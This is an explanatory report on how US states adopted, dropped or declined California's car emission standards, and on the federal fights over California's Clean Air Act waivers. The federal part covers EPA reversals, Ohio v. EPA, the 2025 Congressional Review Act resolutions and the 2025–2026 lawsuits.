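When seven northeastern states added California's greenhouse gas limits in 2005 and early 2006, five of them had Republican governors: George Pataki in New York, Mitt Romney in Massachusetts, Jim Douglas in Vermont, Jodi Rell in Connecticut and Donald Carcieri in Rhode Island. California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, was also a Republican. By 2023, the parties had diverged on adopting California's standards. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in 16 states outside California that year, and ten of those states had adopted ACC II by the end of the year. Vermont was the only one of the other 33 states that had adopted it.

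### Counting adoptions and exits

The table lists each state's first adoption of California's car standards since 1990, New Mexico's return, and every exit before 2025. Where a statute came first, the table shows the parties in power when the agency issued its rule. "Split" means each party held one chamber. The table omits the District of Columbia, which has no governor.

| Year | State | Action | Governor | Legislature | Route |
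|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | New York | Adopted | Democrat | Split | Agency |
| 1992 | Massachusetts | Adopted | Republican | Democratic | Statute |
| 1993 | Maine | Adopted | Republican | Democratic | Agency |
| Late 1990s | Vermont | Adopted | Democrat | Split or Democratic | Agency |
| 1998 | Pennsylvania | Adopted | Republican | Republican | Agency |
| 2004 | Connecticut | Adopted | Republican | Democratic | Statute |
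| 2004 | Rhode Island | Adopted | Republican | Democratic | Agency |
| 2005 | Washington | Adopted | Democrat | Democratic | Statute |
| By early 2006 | New Jersey | Adopted | Democrat | Democratic | Statute |
| 2006 | Oregon | Adopted | Democrat | Split | Agency |
| 2007 | Maryland | Adopted | Democrat | Democratic | Statute |
| 2007 | New Mexico | Adopted | Democrat | Democratic | Agency |
| 2008 | Arizona | Adopted | Democrat | Republican | Agency |
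| 2008 | Florida | Adopted, never in force | Republican | Republican | Agency |
| About 2010 | Delaware | Adopted | Democrat | Democratic | Agency |
| 2012 | Arizona | Repealed | Republican | Republican | Agency |
| 2012 | Florida | Repealed | Republican | Republican | Agency |
| 2013 | New Mexico | Repealed | Republican | Democratic | Agency |
| 2018 | Colorado | Adopted | Democrat | Split | Agency |
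| 2021 | Minnesota | Adopted | Democrat | Split | Agency |
| 2021 | Nevada | Adopted | Democrat | Democratic | Agency, with legislators' approval |
| 2021 | Virginia | Adopted | Democrat | Democratic | Statute |
| 2022 | New Mexico | Readopted | Democrat | Democratic | Agency |
| 2024 | Virginia | Left | Republican | Democratic | Attorney general's opinion |

Before 2010, six of the 14 adoptions came under Republican governors. None of the six adoptions since then did, and all four exits happened under Republicans. With so few decisions, chance could explain some of this pattern. If the six Republican adoptions were spread at random among all 20, there would be about an 8% chance that none fell in the later period. Excluding Florida's unfinished rule and New Mexico's return raises that chance to about 15%. The count also can't separate the effect of party from those of region, income or attitudes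 to climate change.

The legislature seems to have mattered at least as much as the governor. Only Pennsylvania, Arizona and Florida adopted the standards while Republicans held both chambers, and all three did it through an agency. Pennsylvania left out the ZEV quota, Arizona repealed its rule in the first model year it covered, and Florida's rule never took effect. Four of the five northeastern Republican governors of 2005 had Democratic legislatures, and the fifth, Pataki, had a split one.

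Most Republican governors who inherited the standards after 2010 kept them, including Chris Christie in New Jersey, Tom Corbett in Pennsylvania, Paul LePage in Maine, Charlie Baker in Massachusetts, Larry Hogan in Maryland and Phil Scott in Vermont. Hogan had little choice because, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment (2023), a 2007 act required the department to adopt California's program, and only the Democratic legislature could have changed that. So party predicts which states joined after 2010 better than it predicts which ones left.

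### Arizona, New Mexico and Florida

Arizona adopted the standards under Governor Janet Napolitano, a Democrat. The Governor's Regulatory Review Council, which approves agency rules, passed them 5–2, according to the Associated Press' *Arizona OKs New Auto Emissions Rules*. FenderBender's *Arizona governor vetoes attempt to block emissions regulations* reports that Napolitano vetoed a Republican bill that would have barred her environment department from regulating greenhouse gases without the legislature's specific permission.

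Jan Brewer, a Republican, replaced Napolitano in 2009 and ordered a review of the rule. She told the Arizona Daily Star that it was "just not realistic" given the economy and the price of the cars. In November 2011 her spokesman told Arizona Public Radio that the decision to repeal the rule was based on costs and had nothing to do with whether global warming was real (Fischer 2011).

Arizona Capitol Times' *Repeal of 'Clean Cars' program nears finish line* (2011) lists the environment department's reasons for the repeal: federal limits had become nearly as strict as California's, Arizona lacked the infrastructure for electric cars, and a new state law barred pollution rules stricter than federal ones without specific authority. Testimony at the public hearing had overwhelmingly favoured keeping the program, and the American Lung Association had given four Arizona counties, including the one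 that contains Phoenix, an F for air pollution. The review council approved the repeal 5–1 in January 2012, although Fox News reported that the council criticised the department for submitting no data on the rule's economic impact.

New Mexico also adopted California's standards under a Democratic governor, Bill Richardson, and then repealed them under a Republican, Susana Martinez. In 2007, two boards, one for the state and one for the Albuquerque area, adopted nearly identical rules at a joint hearing (City of Albuquerque, 2022). Martinez took office in 2011 and appointed new members to the state board, who first repealed a program to cut greenhouse gases from industrial plants, according to Power Magazine. The board repealed the car rule on November 7, 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Low Emission Vehicle (LEV) Standards*.

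Michelle Lujan Grisham, a Democrat, ordered work on new vehicle standards in January 2019, in her first weeks as governor. Her office cited seven counties close to problematic ozone levels. The state and Albuquerque boards adopted the standards again in May 2022, starting with model year 2026, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico regulators adopt clean car rule* (2022). Western Resource Advocates' *New Mexico Air Quality Decision-Makers Vote to Continue New Clean Car Standards* reports that both boards later rejected a challenge to the rule, the state board by 4–1 and the Albuquerque board unanimously. ACC I's quota ended with model year 2025, before New Mexico's standards began, so the state still needed ACC II to have a quota.

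In Florida the conflict was among Republicans. Governor Charlie Crist, then a Republican, ordered his environment department in July 2007 to copy California's standards. The Republican legislature responded in 2008 with a law that kept any such rule from taking effect until legislators ratified it. A state commission approved the rule 6–1 that December, over what the Associated Press called fierce opposition from car lobbyists. The proposed rule left out the ZEV quota and would not change when California's did.

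Staff of the Florida Legislature's Joint Administrative Procedures Committee still objected that the rule gave a California official power over Florida. Their *Report on DEP Rule 62-285.400* (2009) accepted that a state could copy an existing text. But California's text let the head of CARB's staff approve alternative ways for a manufacturer to comply. If he gave the 2013 Ford Focus special treatment, for example, Florida would have to do the same. The report concluded that this violated the state constitution's limits on delegating power.

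Citing a fixed version of California's rules would answer the usual complaint about automatic updates, but it doesn't answer this objection, because an identical copy has to include California's discretion. On that reasoning, hardly any Florida agency rule could use Section 177 to adopt standards that leave such decisions to California officials. The legislature never had to settle the point, since neither chamber took up the ratification bill in 2009. That May, the Obama administration announced its national standard. Wade Hopping, a lawyer for the carmakers, said in Florida Environments' *Obama vehicle announcement likely ends Fla. debate* that Crist's proposal was dead and that drivers would have no reason to cross into Georgia for cheaper cars. Florida repealed the rule in February 2012 under Rick Scott, also a Republican, but the ratification requirement was still in the state's 2024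 code.

Brewer and Martinez may have cared more than their predecessors about the cost of the rules, but all three repeals also came after the federal government had set its own greenhouse gas limits. A state that dropped California's rules in 2012 therefore gave up much less than it would have in 2008, when there were no federal limits.

### Four new states

States began adopting California's standards again when federal limits looked likely to weaken. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed freezing those limits at 2020 levels, and Colorado's Democratic governor, John Hickenlooper, ordered his regulators to adopt California's low-emission standards. They did so in November by a vote of 8–0, according to Law Week Colorado's *Auto Dealers Challenge Rulemaking for Vehicle Emissions Standards*.

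Colorado's car dealers were among the most vocal opponents of the rule. The state estimated that the rule could add $1,138 to the average price of a new car from model year 2022 and save the owner $1,216 to $1,682 in fuel and maintenance. The dealers put the extra cost above $2,000, which those savings would not cover, and predicted that sales would fall by 4% to 9.4%. Their lawyer told The Colorado Sun (2019) that Colorado was rural and "a truck state", unlike California. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the dealers sued in January 2019, but a state court ruled that the economic harm they alleged did not give them standing.

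The ZEV quota came next, under Governor Jared Polis, another Democrat. This time carmakers negotiated, and two trade associations whose members made about 99% of the light vehicles sold in Colorado submitted a joint proposal with the state in July 2019. Manufacturers would start with a bank of credits and could earn more by selling electric cars before the quota began (Colorado Department of Transportation, *Colorado Officials Announce Agreement to Deliver More Electric Vehicles on Colorado Roads*, 2019). In return, they agreed not to sue (Sierra Club, *Colorado Becomes 10th State to Adopt Zero Emission Vehicle Program*, 2019). The commission approved the quota 8–1 that August. RealVail reported that a coalition of dealers and oil groups still argued that Colorado would lose its authority if EPA took away California's waiver.

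Dealers fought the deal, but carmakers could accept it because many carmakers already sold electric cars in other quota states and could use the credits. Colorado dealers had no such surplus and worried about losing customers to the used-car market or to dealers in neighboring states.

Nevada made a similar bargain in 2021, under Democratic Governor Steve Sisolak. Andrew MacKay, who ran the state's dealers' association, said the chance to earn credits before model year 2025 would make the start easier. A commission of legislators gave final approval in an 8–4 vote, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada will strengthen vehicle emissions standards as ‘Clean Cars’ state*. The environmental group NRDC called the vote bipartisan. Minnesota's dealers were already in court by then, and one supporter of Nevada's rule contrasted the two states in The Nevada Independent.

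In Minnesota, Governor Tim Walz's pollution agency adopted the standards in July 2021 while Republicans controlled the state Senate. Republican senators had tried to use the environment budget to block the rule, and the agency's commissioner, Laura Bishop, resigned that month as they prepared to vote on removing her. According to *States Are Embracing Clean Cars*, a campaign website, the dealers' lawsuit ended when the US Supreme Court declined to hear it.

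Virginia was the only one of the four to adopt by statute. In 2020, Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers there for the first time since the early 1990s, and the next year they passed a law to adopt ACC I. States could thus adopt the standards without agreement between the parties, either through an agency when the legislature was split, as in Colorado and Minnesota, or by statute when one party had the votes, as in Virginia. The research group ICCT (2022) counted 15 states besides California that had both the emission limits and the ZEV quota as of September 2022, and two that had only the limits.

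### Who adopted ACC II

ACC II required much more of these states. California adopted it in August 2022, so other states had only four months to copy it in time for model year 2026.

| State | Adopted | First model year | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | December 2022 | 2026 | Democrat |
| Vermont | December 2022 | 2026 | Republican |
| Washington | December 2022 | 2026 | Democrat |
| Oregon | December 2022 | 2026 | Democrat |
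| Massachusetts | December 2022 | 2026 | Republican |
| Maryland | September 2023 | 2027 | Democrat |
| Colorado | October 2023 | 2027 | Democrat |
| New Mexico | November 2023 | 2027 | Democrat |
| New Jersey | November 2023 | 2027 | Democrat |
| Delaware | November 2023 | 2027 | Democrat |
| Rhode Island | Late 2023 | 2027 | Democrat |

The District of Columbia also adopted it, from model year 2027. Massachusetts issued an emergency rule on December 30, 2022, in Baker's last week as governor, which was early enough to secure model year 2026. Some lists date the state's adoption to March 2023, when the final rule came out under Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat. In Vermont, a legislative committee approved the rule in November 2022, and Scott's administration put it into effect on December 16.

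*The Advanced Clean Cars II Controversy*, a survey by the policy analyst Apadula, notes that Colorado, Delaware and New Mexico adopted ACC II only through model year 2032, when the quota reaches 82%. They could therefore promise large increases in electric sales without committing to the 100% requirement, which was the most controversial part.

Of the 17 states that already had some of California's car standards, six did not adopt ACC II through their own rulemaking: Connecticut, Maine, Minnesota, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Virginia. Four of the six had Democratic governors in 2023. Nine of the 13 states with Democratic governors adopted ACC II, as did two of the four with Republican governors, if Massachusetts counts as adopting under Governor Baker. That difference is small. The partisan divide appears mainly in which states already had California standards and in which party controlled the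 legislature. All 11 adopters had Democratic majorities in both chambers.

Nevada's refusal began before the governorship changed parties. In autumn 2022 Sisolak, who had said he was "thrilled" by the first rule, declined to set a date for ending gasoline sales and said that would be "getting a little over our skis". His Republican opponent, Joe Lombardo, rejected ACC II outright, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada could be next to ban sales of gas-powered cars by 2035*. Lombardo won that November. One dealership executive saw an advantage in staying out, because Californians who didn't want electric cars might come to Nevada to buy. In Florida, the carmakers' lawyer had raised the same point about buyers going to dealers in Georgia.

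Republican legislators elsewhere began trying to prevent adoption. Kentucky passed a law that bars state agencies from adopting standards identical to California's, though its governor was a Democrat. One Minnesota bill would have required agencies to send any rule that cited another state's law to legislative committees 90 days before starting formal rulemaking. Bills to block or undo the standards died in Maryland, New Mexico and Washington, where Democrats held both chambers.

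### Virginia leaves without a repeal

According to *States Are Embracing Clean Cars*, Virginia's 2021 law required the state to adopt California's updates automatically, so ACC II became Virginia law in 2022 without another vote. Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, was governor by then and wanted to repeal the law, but Democrats controlled the state Senate and blocked the attempts. In November 2023, Democrats also won back the House of Delegates.

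On June 5, 2024, Youngkin announced that Virginia would leave California's program at the end of the year. He relied on a formal opinion from Attorney General Jason Miyares, also a Republican, that state law as written did not require Virginia to follow ACC II. Virginia's program had started with model year 2025, the last one ACC I covered, so if ACC II did not apply, Virginia had no California quota from model year 2026 on and Youngkin had no rule to repeal.

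The dispute is about whether a state that copies California's rule automatically adopts the rule that replaces it. Miyares's side can point out that Virginia's air board never adopted ACC II in its own proceeding, and that letting California officials write Virginia law raises the delegation problem Florida's legislative staff had identified. On the other side, the 2021 legislature knew that a state's copy must match California's. A law that lapsed after one model year unless somebody acted again would have achieved very little, so legislators probably didn't intend that. An attorney general's opinion guides state agencies but doesn't bind courts.

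Virginia's exit left the 2021 statute in place, so the dispute continued, but it mattered less in practice after Congress voted against ACC II's waiver in May 2025. Democrat Abigail Spanberger succeeded Youngkin in January 2026. The exit suggests that a statute protects a program much less when the rule it refers to has an end date.

### Connecticut and Maine

Connecticut did not adopt ACC II, even though Democrats held the governorship and large majorities in both chambers. Governor Ned Lamont's administration proposed the rule in 2023. It needed approval from a legislative regulation-review committee with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so Republicans could block it with very little Democratic support. Some Democrats had doubts about the price of electric cars, the supply of chargers in cities and the capacity of the grid. Lamont withdrew the rule in late November 2023, shortly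 before the vote, because it lacked the support to pass. Democratic leaders discussed a compromise early the next year but did not pass one.

Maine's decision began with a petition. State law lets 150 voters ask an agency to start a rulemaking, and in 2023 environmental groups used this process to ask the Board of Environmental Protection to adopt ACC II. Governor Janet Mills was a Democrat, and her party controlled both legislative chambers. The board was due to take its final vote that December but postponed the meeting after a storm cut power to several hundred thousand homes and businesses. Under the two-year rule, the delay meant that the quota could not start until model year 2028. In March 2024 the board rejected the proposal 4–2. Opponents had stressed cold weather, long drives, scarce chargers and power cuts, and some board members thought the legislature should make a decision this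 large.

Maine and Connecticut had adopted the standards decades earlier under Republican governors, but turned down the new version under Democratic ones. Party control can't explain either state's decision. In both states, the people who had to approve the rule included Democrats, or appointees of a Democratic governor, who had accepted California's earlier standards but doubted that their state could meet the new version.

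### Air, distance and the 2035 target

Air quality explains the early adoptions better than the later ones. Colorado adopted the zero-emission vehicle (ZEV) quota while its regulators were struggling with ozone around Denver, according to the Associated Press's *Colorado OKs electric car requirement to fight air pollution* (2019). New Mexico gave a similar reason. But Texas has never adopted California's standards, although Houston and Dallas have worse ozone than most of the adopting states. Arizona dropped the standards even though four of its counties were failing the Lung Association's air quality test.

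Long driving distances and a sparse charging network plausibly made the quota harder to accept in Maine, and dealers made the same argument in Colorado. But Vermont is in the same region as Maine, and the two have the highest rural shares of population in the country. Between 2022 and 2024, Vermont adopted the quota under a Republican governor, while Maine declined to adopt it under a Democratic one.

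Dealers opposed or doubted some version of the rules in Colorado, Minnesota and Nevada, but all three states adopted ACC I. Dealers may have influenced the terms of the rules more than whether states adopted them. In Nevada, they got a credit system they found acceptable, then asked the state to wait several years before going further.

New Mexico offers the clearest evidence that party mattered, because its geography hardly changed between 2007 and 2022 while its decisions changed with each governor. Federal policy explains part of this, since there was no federal greenhouse gas limit in 2007 and there was one that matched California's in 2013. It explains the 2022 readoption less well, because the Biden administration had just tightened the federal limits. Lujan Grisham might have wanted protection against a later president weakening those limits, but a Republican governor could have wanted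 the same thing, and none adopted California's standards in a new state.

ACC II's higher electric-vehicle target best explains why some Democrats refused to adopt it. Colorado regulators expected ACC I to require about 5% of sales to be electric in 2023 and 6.23% in 2025. ACC II started at 35% or 43% and eventually allowed no new gasoline cars except plug-in hybrids. Sisolak accepted ACC I and balked at ACC II within about a year, although his party, Nevada's dealers and the state's geography had not changed. Minnesota's Democrats adopted ACC I in 2021 despite a hostile Senate, but did not adopt ACC II after gaining control of the Senate in 2023.

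## How the federal government can withdraw the permission

If California loses a waiver, other states' copies of that standard immediately become unenforceable, even where legislatures still want them. Since 2008, opponents of California's rules have tried to block or cancel waivers through EPA, the courts and Congress. The next president's appointees reversed EPA's refusals and withdrawals, and no court has struck down a waiver. In 2025, Congress cancelled three waivers in a way that a new president cannot undo alone.

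### EPA changes its mind, 2008 to 2022

In December 2005, California asked for a waiver for its first greenhouse gas limits. EPA published its refusal in March 2008, saying that California did not need the standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions". According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency reasoned that greenhouse gases spread almost evenly around the globe, so their concentration is not particularly connected to conditions in California.

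EPA reversed this decision in July 2009, under President Obama. It now asked whether California needed its own vehicle program as a whole, not whether it needed these particular limits. EPA concluded that it did, because California still had some of the worst smog in the country. EPA used the same test in January 2013, when it granted the waiver for ACC I.

The dispute is over whether "such State standards" in the waiver provision means California's whole program or each standard separately. The first reading fits the 1977 amendment, which lets California compare its standards with the federal ones as a package. But under this reading, EPA can hardly ever refuse a waiver for lack of need while Los Angeles has bad air, even if the rule in question does nothing about smog. The second reading makes it easier for EPA to refuse a waiver on that ground, but it also lets EPA question the need for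 each part of a program that Congress told it to judge as a whole.

In September 2019, under President Trump, EPA went back to the standard-by-standard reading and withdrew the greenhouse gas and ZEV parts of the 2013 waiver. It also argued that federal fuel-economy law made those rules void from the start. At the time, 14 other states and the District of Columbia had copied the greenhouse gas limits, and 12 of those states had copied the ZEV quota too. They all lost the power to enforce these rules when the withdrawal took effect that November.

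EPA restored the waiver in March 2022, under President Biden. It said it had only limited power to reopen an old waiver, that it had misread the need test, and that fuel-economy law was not one of the grounds Congress had given it for denying a waiver. It added that California would pass even the stricter test, because the state faces particular harm from fires, heat and water shortages, and because electric cars reduce smog as well as greenhouse gases. EPA also rejected the idea that a state needs a climate rule only if it can solve climate change on its own.

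The new administration acted before any court had ruled on the 2019 withdrawal, so nobody knows whether EPA may withdraw a waiver at all. Judge Beryl Howell points out in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that the waiver provision does not mention withdrawal.

### *Ohio v. EPA* and the right to sue

Ohio, other states and fuel companies challenged the 2022 restoration in the D.C. Circuit. The states argued that the waiver provision was unconstitutional because it gave California a power that no other state could have. They relied on the doctrine of equal sovereignty, which limits Congress's ability to treat states differently. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court had used that doctrine to strike down part of the Voting Rights Act that required only certain jurisdictions to get federal approval to change their voting rules.

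In April 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Ohio v. EPA*. No court had applied the doctrine to Congress's power over interstate commerce, which covers air pollution that crosses state lines. The court also read *Shelby County* as allowing unequal treatment that is sufficiently related to the problem Congress is trying to solve. The argument threatened the system more than any dispute over a single waiver, because without a waiver provision California would have no standards for other states to copy.

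The fuel companies argued more narrowly that EPA had exceeded its authority under the Clean Air Act. The D.C. Circuit did not decide that claim because it found that the companies lacked standing. To have standing, a challenger must show that the government's action injures it and that winning the case would probably remedy the injury. The companies said the rules reduced demand for gasoline. But the waiver covered cars only up to model year 2025, and carmakers need years to change their plans. The court saw no evidence that carmakers would build more gasoline cars if the court cancelled the waiver.

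The Supreme Court agreed to review only whether the fuel companies had standing to sue, and did not take up Ohio's constitutional claim. In June 2025, in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA*, it reversed the D.C. Circuit and held that they did, because cancelling California's rules would probably relieve at least some of their losses. It did not decide whether the waiver was lawful. In later cases, the ruling lets fuel companies challenge a waiver even when the regulated carmakers do not want to.

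The case went back to the D.C. Circuit, which has repeatedly put it on hold at the parties' request. In March 2026 EPA told the court that it might take further action that would make a ruling unnecessary. A challenge to the waiver for California's truck rules had already been on hold since December 2023. In that case, trucking groups argue that EPA can't let California require electric vehicles without clear permission from Congress. Nineteen states also argue that truck makers did not get the four years' notice they were due. EPA, the defendant in both cases, no longer supports the waivers, so it has little reason to press for a decision.

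### What the Congressional Review Act allows

Congress can change the Clean Air Act or cancel a waiver by passing an ordinary law. But in the Senate, most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. In September 2023 the House voted 222–190 to ban waivers for rules that limit sales of gasoline cars, but the Senate never voted on the bill. The Congressional Research Service counts six bills in recent Congresses that would have restricted or abolished California's waivers, none of which had become law by spring 2025.

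The Congressional Review Act (CRA), passed in 1996, offers a way around the filibuster. It works as follows:

1. A federal agency sends each new rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.
2. Congress then generally has 60 days to act on a joint resolution disapproving the rule.
3. If a Senate committee holds the resolution for 20 days, 30 senators can force it out of the committee.
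4. The Senate can debate it for at most ten hours and cannot amend it, so a simple majority is enough.
5. If the president signs the resolution, the rule has no further effect.

The agency also may not reissue the rule "in substantially the same form", or issue a new one that is substantially the same, unless Congress passes a law allowing it. This makes a CRA resolution harder to reverse than EPA's decisions in 2008 and 2019. A president who supports California can appoint an EPA administrator who wants to grant the waiver again, as Obama and Biden did, but Congress would have to pass a law first.

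It is unclear how different a new California rule would have to be. A quota that reached 80% instead of 100% might still count as substantially the same. Howell expects that even a passing resemblance could tie up a new rule in litigation. A later EPA could also argue that a waiver is not a rule, so the bar does not apply to it. The EPA's opponents would answer that Congress had already treated the earlier waiver as a rule.

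### The three resolutions of 2025

EPA had never sent Congress a California waiver under the CRA, because it had always maintained that waivers were not rules. *Mandate for Leadership*, a policy guide published in 2023 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed using the CRA against "quasi-regulatory actions" as well as regulations. On February 14, 2025, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin announced beside President Trump that he would send Congress three waivers granted under Biden. The oldest dated from April 2023, but the 60-day period starts only when Congress receives a rule, so in EPA's view it had not yet started for these waivers.

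Three senators asked GAO for its opinion. On March 6, GAO repeated its 2023 conclusion about an earlier waiver, that waivers were orders and the CRA did not apply to them. GAO had also asked EPA why it was submitting documents that stated the CRA did not apply, and EPA did not explain. On April 4, the Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's nonpartisan adviser on procedure, reportedly agreed with GAO.

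The House voted anyway, on April 30 and May 1. Several Senate Republicans did not want to overrule the parliamentarian directly, so on May 21 their leader, John Thune, proposed a procedural ruling that avoided a direct vote on her advice. The ruling gave fast-track treatment to any resolution that met the CRA's procedural requirements, or that disapproved of an action GAO had found to be a rule. The Senate adopted it, so a resolution could go ahead based on EPA's submission, even though GAO had concluded the waivers weren't rules. The Senate passed all three resolutions the next day.

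| Waiver | What the California rule does | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Clean Cars II | Requires all new cars to be ZEVs by model year 2035, with a limited allowance for plug-in hybrids | 246–164 | 51–44 |
| Advanced Clean Trucks | Requires 40% to 75% of new truck sales to be zero-emission by model year 2035, depending on the type of truck | 231–191 | 51–45 |
| Omnibus Low NOx | Tightens limits on nitrogen oxides and other pollutants from heavy-duty engines, from model year 2024 | 225–196 | 49–46 |

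Nearly all the votes in favour came from Republicans, but 35 House Democrats supported the resolution on ACC II. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, the centre of the American car industry, was the only Senate Democrat to vote for it. Fewer House Democrats supported the resolutions on the truck rules. Republicans held 220 House seats at the time, so at least 11 Democrats must have voted for the resolution on the Advanced Clean Trucks waiver and at least five for the one on the Omnibus waiver. None of the three resolutions came near 60 votes in the Senate, so they would probably have failed as ordinary bills.

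Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025. They removed the waivers, and so removed the federal basis for other states' copies of California's rules, including those not due to start until model year 2027. They did not repeal California's rules or change Section 177.

### Order or rule?

The CRA covers only rules, so whether it applied depends on how the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies operate, distinguishes rules from orders. A rule is an agency statement that sets law or policy for the future. An order is the outcome of a particular case, including the grant of a license, which the act defines to include a "statutory exemption or other form of permission". The CRA also excludes rules of "particular applicability", meaning those addressed to a named party.

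GAO considers a waiver an order because California asks for permission to enforce a specific regulation, EPA checks the request against the grounds in the statute, and the decision applies to California. GAO added that even if a waiver were a rule, it would be one of particular applicability, because it is addressed to a single state. For the CRA to apply, EPA therefore has to establish both that a waiver is a rule and that it is not one of particular applicability.

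EPA argued in a June 2026 press release that waivers have "prospective, national effects" because they give force to standards in California and every state that copies them. The argument has some merit. The ACC II waiver would have shaped what carmakers sold in a dozen states for a decade, which looks more like setting policy than deciding one applicant's case. EPA had also used rulemaking procedure to withdraw part of a waiver in 2019.

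But orders often affect people who are not parties to them, as a power station's permit affects everyone downwind. When EPA explained in 2009 why a waiver was not a rule, it considered the effects on carmakers and other states. It reasoned that the waiver settled only California's rights and that any effects elsewhere came from other laws. The predecessor of one of the main fuel-industry trade associations relied on EPA's position that year, but by 2021 the association was arguing that a waiver was a "major rule".

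The definition favours California, as both GAO and the parliamentarian said before the Senate voted. It is less clear whether a court can intervene.

### The eleven states' lawsuit

California and ten other states sued in the federal district court for Northern California on the day Trump signed the resolutions. Each of the other ten had adopted at least one of the three rules under Section 177, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. The states claim that EPA had no authority to relabel the waivers as rules, and that the resolutions violate the separation of powers and the states' place in the federal system.

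The federal government moved to dismiss the case in September 2025, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards (California v. United States, N.D. Cal., 3:25-cv-04966)*. Lawyers for the House of Representatives backed dismissal in *Notice of Motion and Motion for Leave to File Brief* (Berry, Tatelman and Daines). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also backed dismissal. Its *California v. United States* summarises its argument that courts cannot hear a claim that Congress broke the CRA while passing a law.

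The defence has two strong points. First, the CRA bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. Second, each resolution passed both chambers and has the president's signature, which is all the Constitution requires of a law. Congress could have cancelled the waivers without the CRA if it had enough votes. The states argue that the Senate let a simple majority do what should have taken 60 votes, but the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules.

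An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, which binds the Northern California court, makes the states' position harder to defend. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2019), an environmental group challenged a CRA resolution that had cancelled a federal rule on hunting in Alaska's wildlife refuges, arguing in part that the Interior Department had sent the rule to Congress too late. The Ninth Circuit held that the review bar kept it from considering such claims. The states can reply that the waivers, unlike the hunting rule, were never rules. If the review bar covers only things done under the CRA, and the CRA covers only rules, then EPA cannot bring a waiver under the bar just by calling it a rule.

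Judge Haywood Gilliam heard arguments on February 19, 2026. He suggested that California's argument was legally untested, but also that there had been "some irregularity" in how Congress acted (Vadum, 2026, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*). Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al* described him as apparently open to dismissing at least some claims, since he said that *Bernhardt* posed "a significant challenge" to them. These remarks suggest that the states will lose at least part of the case. It was still pending in September 2026, and the resolutions remained in force.

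The cancelled truck waivers have led to a separate lawsuit over enforcement. In *Daimler Truck North America LLC*, four makers of heavy trucks, Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo, dispute California's power to regulate them after the resolutions. They had earlier agreed with CARB to meet its truck standards. The federal government supports the manufacturers. *Feds Say Calif. 'Clean Trucks' Pact Usurps Emissions Rules* (Chiem, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government urged the judge to strike down California's continued efforts to enforce stricter standards on truck makers. The First Circuit held in 2000 that California's earlier agreements with carmakers were not "standards", which may help California. But California made those agreements when it could still regulate instead, and a court might not apply that holding to an agreement that replaces a preempted rule.

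### Four older waivers

On June 12, 2026, exactly a year after Trump signed the resolutions, EPA announced that it had sent Congress four more waivers as rules:

- the 2009 waiver for California's first greenhouse gas limits on cars
- the 2013 waiver for ACC I
- the 2022 decision that restored the parts of the ACC I waiver withdrawn in 2019
- a waiver, published in January 2025, for limits on small engines such as those in lawn mowers and leaf blowers

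On July 22 it added two waivers for ships and harbour craft. By August 10, members of Congress had introduced 13 resolutions against these six waivers.

The 2013 waiver matters most to states that have copied California's car rules. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* reports that California has been trying to fall back on ACC I since it lost ACC II. In 2019, EPA withdrew only the greenhouse gas and ZEV parts of the waiver. A resolution against the whole 2013 decision would also cancel its limits on smog-forming pollutants and soot, which the Congressional Research Service describes as far less controversial than the greenhouse gas rules. It would also affect Pennsylvania, which never adopted the ZEV quota.

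California sued EPA in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., on June 22, this time without other states. On September 2, Judge Howell granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. Each of the four waivers had stated that the CRA did not apply "because this action is not a rule". EPA's lawyers denied that the agency had reclassified the waivers as rules and said it had simply sent Congress a report. They did not argue that the waivers were rules. Howell concluded that EPA had either changed the waivers' legal status or misled Congress. She assumed that it had been honest with Congress, and therefore that it had changed their status.

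The CRA's bar on judicial review was the main obstacle, and the judge applied it to only one of two things EPA had done. She agreed that courts could not review EPA's sending of a report to Congress, because that is an action under the CRA. But she held that deciding a waiver is a rule is a decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts routinely review. If the bar covered that decision too, an agency could escape review of any license or personnel decision by sending it to Congress as a "rule".

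She also had to find an injury that a court could fix. California's biggest worry was that Congress would cancel the waivers, but this didn't count because a court can't order Congress not to vote. Two lesser injuries qualified. First, relabelling a waiver as a rule removes a license holder's right to written notice and a chance to correct problems before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw the license. Second, California was spending money on replacement plans, because it uses the waived standards to meet federal air-quality limits and could lose highway funds if it fell short.

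The injunction bars EPA from reclassifying any more of California's waivers. It also orders the agency to restore the earlier position as far as it can, including by withdrawing or correcting its June press release. Congress still has EPA's letters and could vote on the resolutions at any time, so Grist went too far in reporting that the judge had blocked the effort to overturn the older standards. The injunction does make a vote politically harder, since senators could no longer say they were relying on EPA's judgment that the waivers were rules. A simple majority would be enough for these waivers too if the Senate followed its 2025 precedent, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026) explains.

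The two lawsuits raise the same question about waivers at different stages:

| | The eleven states' case | California's 2026 case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | District of Columbia |
| Waivers | Three newer ones, cancelled by Congress | Four older ones, still in force when California sued |
| What a win would do | Bring the cancelled waivers back | Undo EPA's new label and stop it from relabelling others |
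| Main obstacle | Three laws that the president has signed | The CRA's review bar |
| Latest stage | Awaiting a ruling on dismissal after the February 2026 hearing | Injunction granted in September 2026 and under appeal |

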